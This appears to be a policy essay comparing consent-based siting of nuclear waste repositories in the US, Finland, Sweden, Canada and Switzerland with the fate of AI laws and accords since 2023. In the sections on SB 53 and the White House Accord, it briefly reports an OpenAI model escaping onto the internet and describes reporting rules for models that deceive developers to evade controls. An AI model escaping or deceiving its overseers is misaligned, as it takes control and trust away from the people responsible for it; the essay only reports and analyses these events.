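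The 1987 decision is therefore still law, but it has not been carried out. Yucca Mountain is the only site the law allows, yet the waste sits at 80 places around the country, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor. By September 2025, the government had paid utilities and other reactor owners $12.2 billion because it broke its promise to take the fuel, Larson reports. Nevada was partly lucky, since a state without the Senate's majority leader might have lost. But a project that needs money from Congress every year for decades gives its opponents many chances to stop it.

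### Finland and Sweden ask first

Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the government cannot approve a waste site unless the local council agrees. Posiva, a company owned by the nuclear operators, studied four places and chose Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki that already had two reactors. Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7 in favor in January 2000. The government then approved the plan, and parliament ratified it in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

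That decision has survived six parliamentary elections. On October 22, 2026, Finland's government granted the world's first operating license for a permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel, 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). The license covers about 3,300 canisters, and Posiva expects burials to continue until the 2120s. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) puts the first burial in early 2027. But Posiva gave no detailed schedule when quoted in World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), and the regulator must still inspect the site before it opens.

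The repository had expert review as well as Eurajoki's consent. The regulator and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). Xinhua also notes that Finnish law forbids importing nuclear waste for disposal, so Eurajoki knew it was agreeing to take only Finland's waste.

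In the 1980s, SKB, the Swedish nuclear industry's waste company, drilled test holes without local consent and met protests at one place after another. In 1992, it began seeking consent by inviting every Swedish municipality to volunteer. Two remote northern towns, Storuman and Malå, let SKB make preliminary studies and then voted on whether it should continue. SKB left both towns after 71% of voters in Storuman said no in 1995 and 54% in Malå did in 1997.

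SKB then concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities. Two of them, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, competed for the repository, and in 2009 SKB picked Forsmark, in Östhammar, because it had better rock. The industry had agreed to spend 2 billion kronor on development in the two municipalities, and three quarters of it would go to the loser. Östhammar's council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7 in 2020, and the national government approved it in 2022. SKB broke ground in January 2025, as Joule Post notes, and does not expect to bury any fuel until the late 2030s.

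Consent came slowly in both countries, and not everyone was satisfied. In 2018, a Swedish environmental court advised against the repository unless SKB could resolve doubts about how fast its copper canisters would corrode. Environmental groups still had those doubts when the government approved the project.

### Canada and the new American plan

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the nuclear industry funds, began looking for a community willing to host a waste repository in 2010. Twenty-two communities came forward, and any of them could withdraw. By 2024, two areas remained. In South Bruce, a farming district near one of the world's largest nuclear plants, 51.2% voted to accept the repository. In Ignace, a northern Ontario town of about 1,200 people far from any nuclear plant, 77% of those who took part in a local poll were in favor.

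The organization also needed agreement from Indigenous nations. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted in November 2024 to allow detailed study of the Ignace site, and the organization chose that site within weeks. But Eagle Lake, another nation, argued in court that the site was on its territory too and that it should have had the same say. The project still has to pass a federal review that will take years, so nobody yet knows whether this consent will last.

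The United States is now trying something similar. In July 2026, the White House was seeking to move past Yucca Mountain and store waste in states that want it, according to Northey and Camacho (2026, *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*). Nevada's Democrats also want to move past Yucca Mountain. The state's senators proposed a bill in August to block the site permanently (Portuondo, 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*). By October, Representative Dina Titus and others had reintroduced legislation to end the site's role as the only repository (Boger, 2026, *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes*).

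The new plan offers states things they want along with the waste. A "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus" could make fuel, recycle it, dispose of it and host new reactors. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) promises up to $50 billion in investment and nearly 25,000 jobs from a campus. The department received 28 applications from 26 states and chose five contenders. BNN Bloomberg's *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help* (2026) describes the states as offering to take waste in return for federal help and jobs. On December 1, the department chose Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to go forward, but it has no final agreement with any of them (KSL, *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*).

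So far the consent has come mainly from governors. Utah's governor wants a campus in Tooele County, and a large part of what the federal government wants in return is for the state to accept other states' waste. KSL quotes a local environmental group that hopes Utah will refuse it. In the 1990s, the leaders of the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes, a small Native American tribe in the same county, agreed to store spent fuel on their reservation. Utah's politicians fought the plan despite the tribe's consent, and the federal government blocked it in 2006. If residents object this time, the next governor could win votes by withdrawing the state's consent.

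### Knowledge, refusal, trust and money

The cases differ in several ways at once, so it helps to separate them.

| Site | What residents knew | Whether they could refuse | Whom they trusted | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyhl | Little at first; many learned during the protests | The village could refuse to sell the land, but its neighbors had no say | Few opponents trusted a state that was both owner and licensor | Taxes and jobs for Wyhl, almost nothing for the winegrowers nearby |
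| Shoreham | How crowded their roads were | Not formally, but the county could refuse to plan an evacuation | The county more than the utility | Taxes that made the local schools rich, but higher electricity bills |
| Yucca Mountain | That most scientists thought the risk small; most residents disagreed | The state could, but Congress could override it | Few trusted the Department of Energy | Up to $20 million a year if the state gave up its right to object |
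| Olkiluoto | What living beside reactors was like | Yes, fully | The regulator and the plant's operator | Taxes, jobs, and a lease on a manor house that helped pay for a new old people's home |
| Forsmark | What living beside reactors was like, and what experts hired by the municipality thought | Yes, with a narrow exception for the national government | Mostly the local industry and the regulator | Jobs and a quarter of the industry's development money |
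| Ignace | What they had learned in 14 years of meetings and studies | Yes, until the town signed in 2024 | Opinion was divided, but most who voted trusted the waste organization | Jobs and about C$170 million over 80 years |

The power to refuse a nuclear waste project fits the outcomes better than public knowledge does. The projects that are going ahead are in the communities that could reliably say no. Nevadans had heard far more about nuclear waste by 2002 than most Finns had, yet Nevada's project failed and Finland's went ahead. But most host communities with a real veto also had trust, jobs and a nuclear plant, and any of these might explain the result.

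The two northern Swedish towns had the same right to refuse as Östhammar and they refused, so a veto alone does not make people agree. In Finland, surveys in the late 1990s found majorities in favor of the repository in the two candidate municipalities with a reactor and majorities against it in the two without. People near a plant often work there or know someone who does, and the waste is already stored in a pool or cask nearby, so burying it 400 meters underground may make them safer. Families who were afraid of the reactors may also have moved away long ago.

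South Bruce and Ignace don't fit this pattern. South Bruce, near the huge plant, was almost evenly divided, while remote Ignace was strongly in favor. Ignace had been losing people and jobs for years, which probably made the offer more attractive, whereas South Bruce had good farmland and more to lose.

The veto seems to have worked mainly by separating willing towns from unwilling ones. If SKB had been able to overrule Storuman, it might have spent 20 years fighting a town where 71% of voters wanted it to leave. Instead, it lost a few years and found a place that would cooperate. Consent had this benefit even if Östhammar agreed largely for the jobs.

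### Why an offer of money halved support

If hosts agree partly for the benefits, paying them more should increase agreement. In "The Cost of Price Incentives" (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this in Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village of about 2,100 people that was a candidate site for storing low- and medium-level nuclear waste.

In 1993, interviewers asked 305 residents whether they would vote to accept the site if experts had examined the plan and the national parliament had chosen their village. Just over half (50.8%) said they would. The interviewers then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum ranging from about $2,200 to $6,500, and support fell to 24.6%. When the interviewers offered more to those who refused, up to $8,700, only one person switched to accepting.

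The researchers found the same effect in a second survey. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that support among 206 residents of other possible host communities fell from 41.0% to 27.4% when they were offered compensation. The amount offered made no difference in either survey.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain the fall as "crowding out". Many people first said yes out of civic duty, because the country had to put its waste somewhere and experts had found that their village was the best place. The offer of money made accepting the waste look like a business deal, and people who would have taken it for nothing did not want to sell their safety. Many who refused the money said they could not be bribed.

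Economists such as Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have shown how the offer could also work as a signal. People don't expect to be paid to accept something harmless, so an offer suggests that the government knows of a danger. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20% chance that the site is dangerous, and believes that governments offer money for 80% of dangerous sites and 20% of safe ones. Out of 100 such sites, 20 would be dangerous and 80 would be safe, and 16 in each group would come with an offer. Half of all offers would therefore involve a dangerous site, so hearing of the money should raise her estimate from 20% to 50%. She could then refuse because of the danger, even if she didn't care about civic duty.

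Frey and Oberholzer-Gee considered this possibility and asked residents whether they saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk. Only about 6% did. This is evidence against the idea that the payment signaled danger, but it isn't decisive. Being offered any payment at all might worry people, whatever its size, and they may not know why their own answer changed. The order of the questions could also matter. Someone who has just agreed to a site for nothing, and then hears that everyone will receive thousands of dollars a year, may wonder what the first question left out. A better test would offer money to a random half of the sample and ask everyone how dangerous they thought the site was.

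The village's later decisions also make it hard to conclude that payment ruins consent. In 1994, a town meeting in Wolfenschiessen accepted the site along with yearly payments to the municipality. People may feel differently about money for a school or road than about cash for themselves, and they may prefer a deal they negotiated to one parliament announced. Eurajoki and Östhammar also received money for public purposes, with no obvious loss of support.

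Wolfenschiessen's consent still did not produce a waste site, because voters in the surrounding canton of Nidwalden used the canton's veto in 1995 and again in 2002. The Swiss parliament then abolished the cantonal veto in a new nuclear law, which shows that a right to refuse can be lost after people use it. In 2022 the waste agency chose a site near the German border for all the country's nuclear waste.

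*Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people across the country. Offering yearly rebates did not significantly reduce opposition to the repository. Opposition depended instead on how serious people thought the risk was to future generations and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the site. Nevadans had some reason for doubt, because the federal government had exploded nuclear weapons in the open air at a range next to Yucca Mountain until 1962, while telling people downwind that they were safe.

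### Whether education campaigns changed minds

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman report that many officials and experts in the nuclear industry blamed Nevada's opposition on irrationality and ignorance. They quote one physicist who called waste disposal a "non-risk" whose technical problems were "embarrassingly easy" to solve. If ignorance caused the opposition, the remedy was to explain the facts.

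SourceWatch's *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste*, an account from a critic of the industry, reports that Nevadans opposed the proposed Yucca Mountain waste repository by about four to one in 1991. That year the American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry group, hired political consultants from both parties and paid for television advertisements. It told people that the risks were small and that studies of the mountain should proceed.

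The campaign failed. In *The Nevada initiative: A risk communication fiasco*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) concluded that its managers had misunderstood what the dispute was about, had been caught covertly trying to manipulate opinion, and above all lacked the public's trust. The three researchers had also done survey work for the state of Nevada, which opposed the repository, so they may not have been impartial. But the state's politicians went on opposing the repository, so they evidently did not think the advertisements had won over their voters.

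Even perfectly informed residents would still have had some objections. Las Vegas depends on tourism, and Slovic, Layman and colleagues expected in *Perceived Risk, Stigma, and Potential Economic Impacts* that a repository would put off visitors, retired people and businesses, especially after any accident or sign of mismanagement. A hotel owner who knew the repository was safe could still oppose it because guests who didn't know that might stay away.

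In 1976 and 1977, Austria's government held public debates around the country between experts for and against nuclear power. It hoped to build support for the plant it was finishing at Zwentendorf, but the debates also gave opponents a national platform. In a referendum in November 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected starting the finished plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Some of them probably voted no because the chancellor had hinted that he would resign if he lost. Parliament banned nuclear power a month later, and the ban has lasted 48 years. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 helped turn the narrow majority against nuclear power into a settled national position.

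Other exercises moved opinion the other way or hardly at all. The Korean panel on two reactors shifted toward finishing them. In Sweden, about 80,000 people joined government-funded study circles on energy in 1974, and most seem to have stayed undecided. None of these efforts had a control group, but they give little support to the idea that learning about nuclear power makes people accept it. Advertising from an interested party did worst. Östhammar's approach looks more promising, because a national waste fund paid for the municipality to hire its own experts, who had no reason to please SKB.

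### Why frontier AI has no host community

Consent-based siting requires deciding whose consent counts, and many of these disputes were about that. Wyhl accepted a nuclear plant that neighboring communities opposed. Wolfenschiessen and the Goshutes agreed to host waste sites, but a canton stopped the first and a state stopped the second. In each case, though, everyone involved could at least identify the place where the risk was greatest.

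Frontier AI has no single host community that bears the risk and could consent to it. A model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers people thousands of miles from the computers that trained it. A town can refuse a data center, but the company can train the same model somewhere else. Giving everyone at risk a veto would not work either, because one refusal anywhere would stop every model. A national legislature could require permission before a release, but a majority would then be accepting the risk for the minority and for people in other countries.

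AI models also change much faster than plans for a waste site. Sweden's repository still uses a basic design that SKB published in 1983, so people in Östhammar could spend decades studying one plan. A company may replace a frontier model within months, and a community that had agreed to the first model would have to start again.

Governments could still use some of these methods for AI. They could pay for independent experts who answer to the public, or let a regulator stop a training run at agreed points, much as Finland's regulator can keep Olkiluoto closed even after the government has licensed it. These methods might make rules on AI more trustworthy, but they would not amount to local consent. People in the French villages across the Rhine had no vote on Wyhl, although they lived closer to the site than most of the Germans whose government approved it. Most people in the world are in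 a similar position when an American company decides whether to release a model.

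## AI policy since 2023: what lasted and what was reversed

AI rules have been tested for far less time than plans for nuclear waste. The first American policy written for frontier AI dates from October 2023 and lasted less than 15 months. Enough policies have followed to show roughly which kinds last and whether voters' knowledge or concern helped them.

### What keeps a reform alive

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened after the passage of American laws that helped the general public a little and hurt some organized group a lot. That also fairly describes most rules on frontier AI. He thought such laws are in most danger after they pass, because the public loses interest while the group that lost keeps paying attention.

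In his account, a reform survives if it changes which groups are powerful and what they have invested in. Until 1978, a federal board decided where U.S. airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress ended that system and later abolished the board. Airlines built hubs to suit an open market, discount airlines grew, and several old companies collapsed. Anyone who then wanted the old rules back would have had to rebuild the agency and persuade airlines to write off their investments, whether or not passengers understood any of this.

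The Tax Reform Act of 1986 fared much worse. It lowered tax rates and paid for this by closing loopholes. But no businesses depended on a simple tax code, and the lobbyists who wanted loopholes stayed in Washington. Over the next 20 years, Congress made thousands of changes and restored many of the tax breaks. The Medicare act of 1988 lasted less than two years. Older people had to start paying for it before many of its benefits began, so it had angry opponents and few people who wanted to keep it.

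If Patashnik is right, an AI rule's survival depends less on what voters know than on who would lose money or work if it disappeared. The losers might include firms that sell safety audits, or an AI company that has already paid to comply and does not want to be undercut by rivals that haven't. Such interests protect bad policies too, as farm subsidies show.

### Biden's executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required companies training the largest models to report them to the government and share safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump took office. Republicans had promised in their platform to cancel the order, and Trump did so on January 20, 2025, without needing a vote in Congress. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts the order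 among several successes that safety advocates won by working inside governments but that proved fragile.

Hardly anyone had come to depend on the order, and companies that had been sending in reports could simply stop. Patashnik's account predicts a reversal in such cases, but the new president's promise to revoke the order is enough to explain it.

Another Biden initiative that survived was the AI Safety Institute, which his administration set up in late 2023 to test models. Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies. Britain's Conservative government also launched an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, changing "Safety" in its name to "Security". Transformer notes that the British institute had recruited leading technical staff from AI companies, whom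 a new government would have found hard to replace.

Probably few voters have heard of either institute, so their survival is fairly good evidence that experts can sustain policy without public attention. But neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model, so companies had little reason to want them gone.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, or risk a lawsuit from the state. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. A majority of voters supported it in a poll that a critic of the bill helped write, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress from California opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it singled out expensive models whether or not anyone used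 them for something risky.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended that companies disclose more. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, mostly requires disclosure. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who reveal dangers, but it does not require outside audits or a way to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

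The same governor vetoed one bill and signed the other, so a change of government cannot explain the difference. The signed bill left out the costly parts of the vetoed one. Its duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. Developers must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. If a model escapes and nobody is hurt, they must report it only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could probably have argued that its model's escape in September did not qualify.

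New York's RAISE Act became milder in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to drop this ban and bring the law close to California's. She kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

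Leicht would see both laws as moderate rules that companies accepted for fear of harsher ones, while Culpepper would see companies quietly getting rid of whatever was expensive. Both descriptions fit. The failed bill probably helped SB 53, because a disclosure law looked modest by comparison.

### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected. Senate leaders tried to save the ban by attaching it to federal broadband funding, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter version. She then abandoned the deal, and on July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

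That vote makes opposition look more complete than it was, because even the ban's main supporters voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. Blackburn's change of mind fits Patashnik's account well. In 2024, Tennessee had passed a law against using AI to copy a singer's voice without permission, and Nashville's music industry wanted to keep it. Child safety groups defended other state laws. The senators were protecting people who already had something to lose, and rules on frontier AI survived along with the other laws.

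The White House kept trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in March 2026, and that in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. None of these moves was a statute, and EPIC, a privacy group, argued each time that the administration had no power to cancel state law.

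Colorado weakened its 2024 AI Act, which covered software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The law had not yet taken effect when Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. The federal government evidently got some of what it wanted from Colorado without winning a case or passing a law.

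Congress has been slower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

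The July text would also have barred states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. In November, Trahan instead proposed a federal "floor" that would let states keep stricter rules. For example, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Broadband Breakfast notes that somebody would still have to decide which state laws are stricter, which is harder when two laws impose different kinds of requirements, not just different numbers.

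### Europe postpones its own law

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and was supposed to apply in stages. Its ban on a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behavior, began in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026. The largest part of the law, on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, was also due to apply that month. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a 2026 amendment postponed it to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

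The EU delayed the rule partly because companies had no detailed standards to follow. It had asked two standards bodies to write them by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a second one in August, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard. In Patashnik's terms, companies could hardly invest in complying without those standards, so few lost anything when the EU put the rule off. Business groups had also lobbied for a delay, and European leaders worried about falling behind the United States and China.

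Critics disagree about how much the amendment changed. Raposo (2026), who considers the law too demanding, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, because the same duties will take effect later. That may be right as a reading of the law, but the delay gives companies 16 months without those duties and a chance to lobby for another delay.

According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendment also widened restrictions on AI-made child abuse material and on intimate deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people. The new rule followed an outcry in January 2026, when users of Musk's chatbot Grok had been making such images of women and children. The EU thus postponed rules that few people had heard of while adding one that many people wanted, which supports the idea that people's concern can produce policy even when they lack detailed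 knowledge. The Belgian citizens' panel had asked for stricter treatment of deepfakes two years earlier, but there is no sign that its request had any effect.

The amendment barely changed the rules for the most capable models, which is surprising if Europe was simply giving in to industry. Most large American developers, though not Meta, had already signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. They had less to gain from a delay than the thousands of ordinary businesses that use high-risk software.

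### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord came nine days after OpenAI's model got onto the internet. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

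The accord had no dates until the White House announced some on December 3. The companies are to form internal safety teams, hire auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they should have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

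The promised controls respond fairly directly to the September escape. The White House wanted them to stop models from entering digital systems "in unexpected ways", according to a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Trump had cancelled his predecessor's reporting rules but was now asking for audits, so alarming events can apparently bring a policy back after a change of government has ended it.

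Voluntary promises have a mixed record, however. Leading AI companies made a set of them to President Biden in 2023. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on whether they had publicly shown that they were keeping those promises, and the average score was about 50%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed. The new accord could last longer if auditors build a business around it, but a company can stop paying an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

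### Comparing their fates

The entries on public attention below are rough judgments from news coverage, and most of those on public knowledge are guesses.

| Policy | Public attention | Public knowledge | Industry position | Legal form | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order, 2023 | Some at first | Probably low | Divided | Executive order | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
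| SB 1047, 2024 | High in California for a few weeks | Low | Mostly opposed | State bill | Newsom vetoed it |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 | Low | Probably low | Mostly opposed | State law | The state replaced it before it took effect |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Low | 28% of Germans had heard of the Act | Many businesses wanted a delay | EU law | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Low | As above | Most large developers signed the code | EU law | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
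| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Moderate | Probably low | Many large companies in favor | Part of a federal budget bill | The Senate removed it |
| SB 53, 2025 | Low | Probably low | Divided, with Anthropic in favor | State law | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Moderate in New York | Probably low | Opposed at first, then softened | State law | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House Accord, 2026 | High | Unknown | Six companies signed | Voluntary promise | First deadlines fall on December 31 |

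Public knowledge was low nearly everywhere, so it cannot explain why some of these policies survived. The table therefore does not support the claim that a policy needs an informed public to last three years. It also cannot show whether an informed public would have saved the policies that failed, since none of them had one. It does not test citizens' assemblies either, because no government adopted any of these policies on an assembly's recommendation.

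Cost to industry fits the outcomes better. The rules now in force mainly require companies to document their practices and report incidents. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules, which required more, never took effect in their original form. A law is easy to weaken between its passage and its effective date because nobody has yet benefited from it, and the RAISE Act is nearing the end of that period.

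### What people asked for in autumn 2026

Three polls from September 2026 gave similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, in which 64% of adults, including 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

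The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 91% thought it was important for the country to establish "guardrails" for AI. When it asked about making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favor and 9% were against. That question is more informative than most because it mentions a trade-off.

Reports of rogue AI agents were in the news during the poll, so some of this alarm may have been temporary. But the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own lives, 53%, had hardly changed since March. Although 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%).

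People gave much less guidance about who should act. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% thought neither party could do a good job. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a report on the same survey, adds that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. The political scientist Matt Levendusky had argued in the spring that either party could gain by persuading people it had the right approach, but neither had done so by autumn.

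Where people lack informed views on AI policy, partisan loyalty may shape their opinions before persuasion does. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the narrowest on any issue in the survey.

### Did AI matter in the midterms?

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI groups spent $79 million across 68 seats.

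The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, which was a warning to legislators who make enemies in the industry. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a sign that voters disliked AI rules. Bores said the spending had helped "to elevate the issue of AI".

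After that, the industry's groups became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that they changed tactics because of a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI groups had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's figures as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. If it did, voters lost the kind of clue that had helped Californians vote on insurance.

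Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive November race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The results probably had more to do with party than with AI, since Democrats won both houses of Congress and most Republicans backed by Public First lost too.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by the two industries lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by November 4. Cryptocurrency companies spent $170 million of the $250 million. A later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), argues that crypto groups have power in Congress mainly because legislators fear their money, and that legislators now have less reason to fear it. The same may be true of AI companies, in which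 case the election could help AI rules even though few people based their votes on them.

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the 2026 midterm campaign. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centers helped Democrats in several important races. Both can be right, because a local grievance can decide a close race without becoming a national issue. Smith also reports that technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, which suggests that investors expected the result to have consequences.

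### Why broad support seldom becomes law

Policy on other issues, too, often differs from what most people want. About nine in ten Americans favored background checks for all gun buyers in 2013, but a bill to extend them failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. "The Democratic Deficit in the States" (2012), by the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared 39 policies in all 50 states with public opinion in each state. It found that state policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, though more often on issues that the public paid attention to.

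A legislator can lose votes by supporting a popular policy if its opponents care about it much more than its supporters do. Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% for independent safety standards and 9% against. Suppose that 2% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, compared with 30% of the opponents, some of whom work for AI companies or own their shares. A legislator who voted for the standards would then gain 1.7% of voters and lose 2.7%, so she would have an electoral reason to oppose them. If 4% of the supporters would change their vote, she would have a reason to support the standards instead. Navigator found that only 21% of Americans put AI among their five main issues. That share is rising, but it suggests that few supporters care enough to change their vote.

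Lobbying makes the imbalance worse. Opponents of an AI bill can hire people to read every clause. Instead of defeating the bill, they can ask for a later starting date, a higher threshold or a narrower definition of an incident, and hardly any voter will notice. This happened in some form to most of the laws in the table.

Voters' demands are also vague enough for politicians to satisfy them by doing little. The accord provides auditors and safety teams, so an administration can fairly tell people who asked for guardrails that they have some. Pollsters seldom ask people to choose between goals. About eight in ten adults in Fortune's report thought it very important to keep AI under human control, about as many wanted the government to protect workers, and most also wanted economic growth. A legislator can cite one of these answers to justify voting for or against almost any AI bill.

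Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told interviewers that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and thought there was nothing he could do to control AI. None of the frontier AI laws passed so far would protect his job, and he gave no sign of having heard of them. To win his support for mandatory incident reports, campaigners have to explain how the reports would help him or earn enough trust that he takes their word for it.

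Congress is also an obstacle. Party leaders decide which bills reach the floor, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto what passes. An American AI law would therefore be hard to pass, but also hard to repeal. The same obstacles protected the states in 2025, when opponents of the ban on state AI laws only had to keep its supporters from holding a majority.

### Data centers: strong concern, but about what?

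Opposition to data centers shows that local governments can act quickly when people care a great deal about an issue. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Strong opposition had grown further by summer. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures across the country, Stan reports.

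Councils had been turning data centers away for more than a year before that. In August 2025, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to bring a huge data center called Project Blue into the city, after residents packed public meetings to object to its use of water and power. The next month, Google withdrew its plan for a data center in Indianapolis just before a council vote it expected to lose. In December, the council in Chandler, Arizona, voted 7–0 to reject another. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema had urged Chandler to approve it while the city still had a choice, because she expected the federal government to override local rules.

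These councils could act without a national majority. Residents did not need to learn how a neural network works, because they knew their own water supply and electricity bills and could see who was voting. Concern about bills may have motivated them, since only 14% of Americans in Annenberg's survey expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs. Dewey's point that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches applies here better than anywhere else in AI policy.

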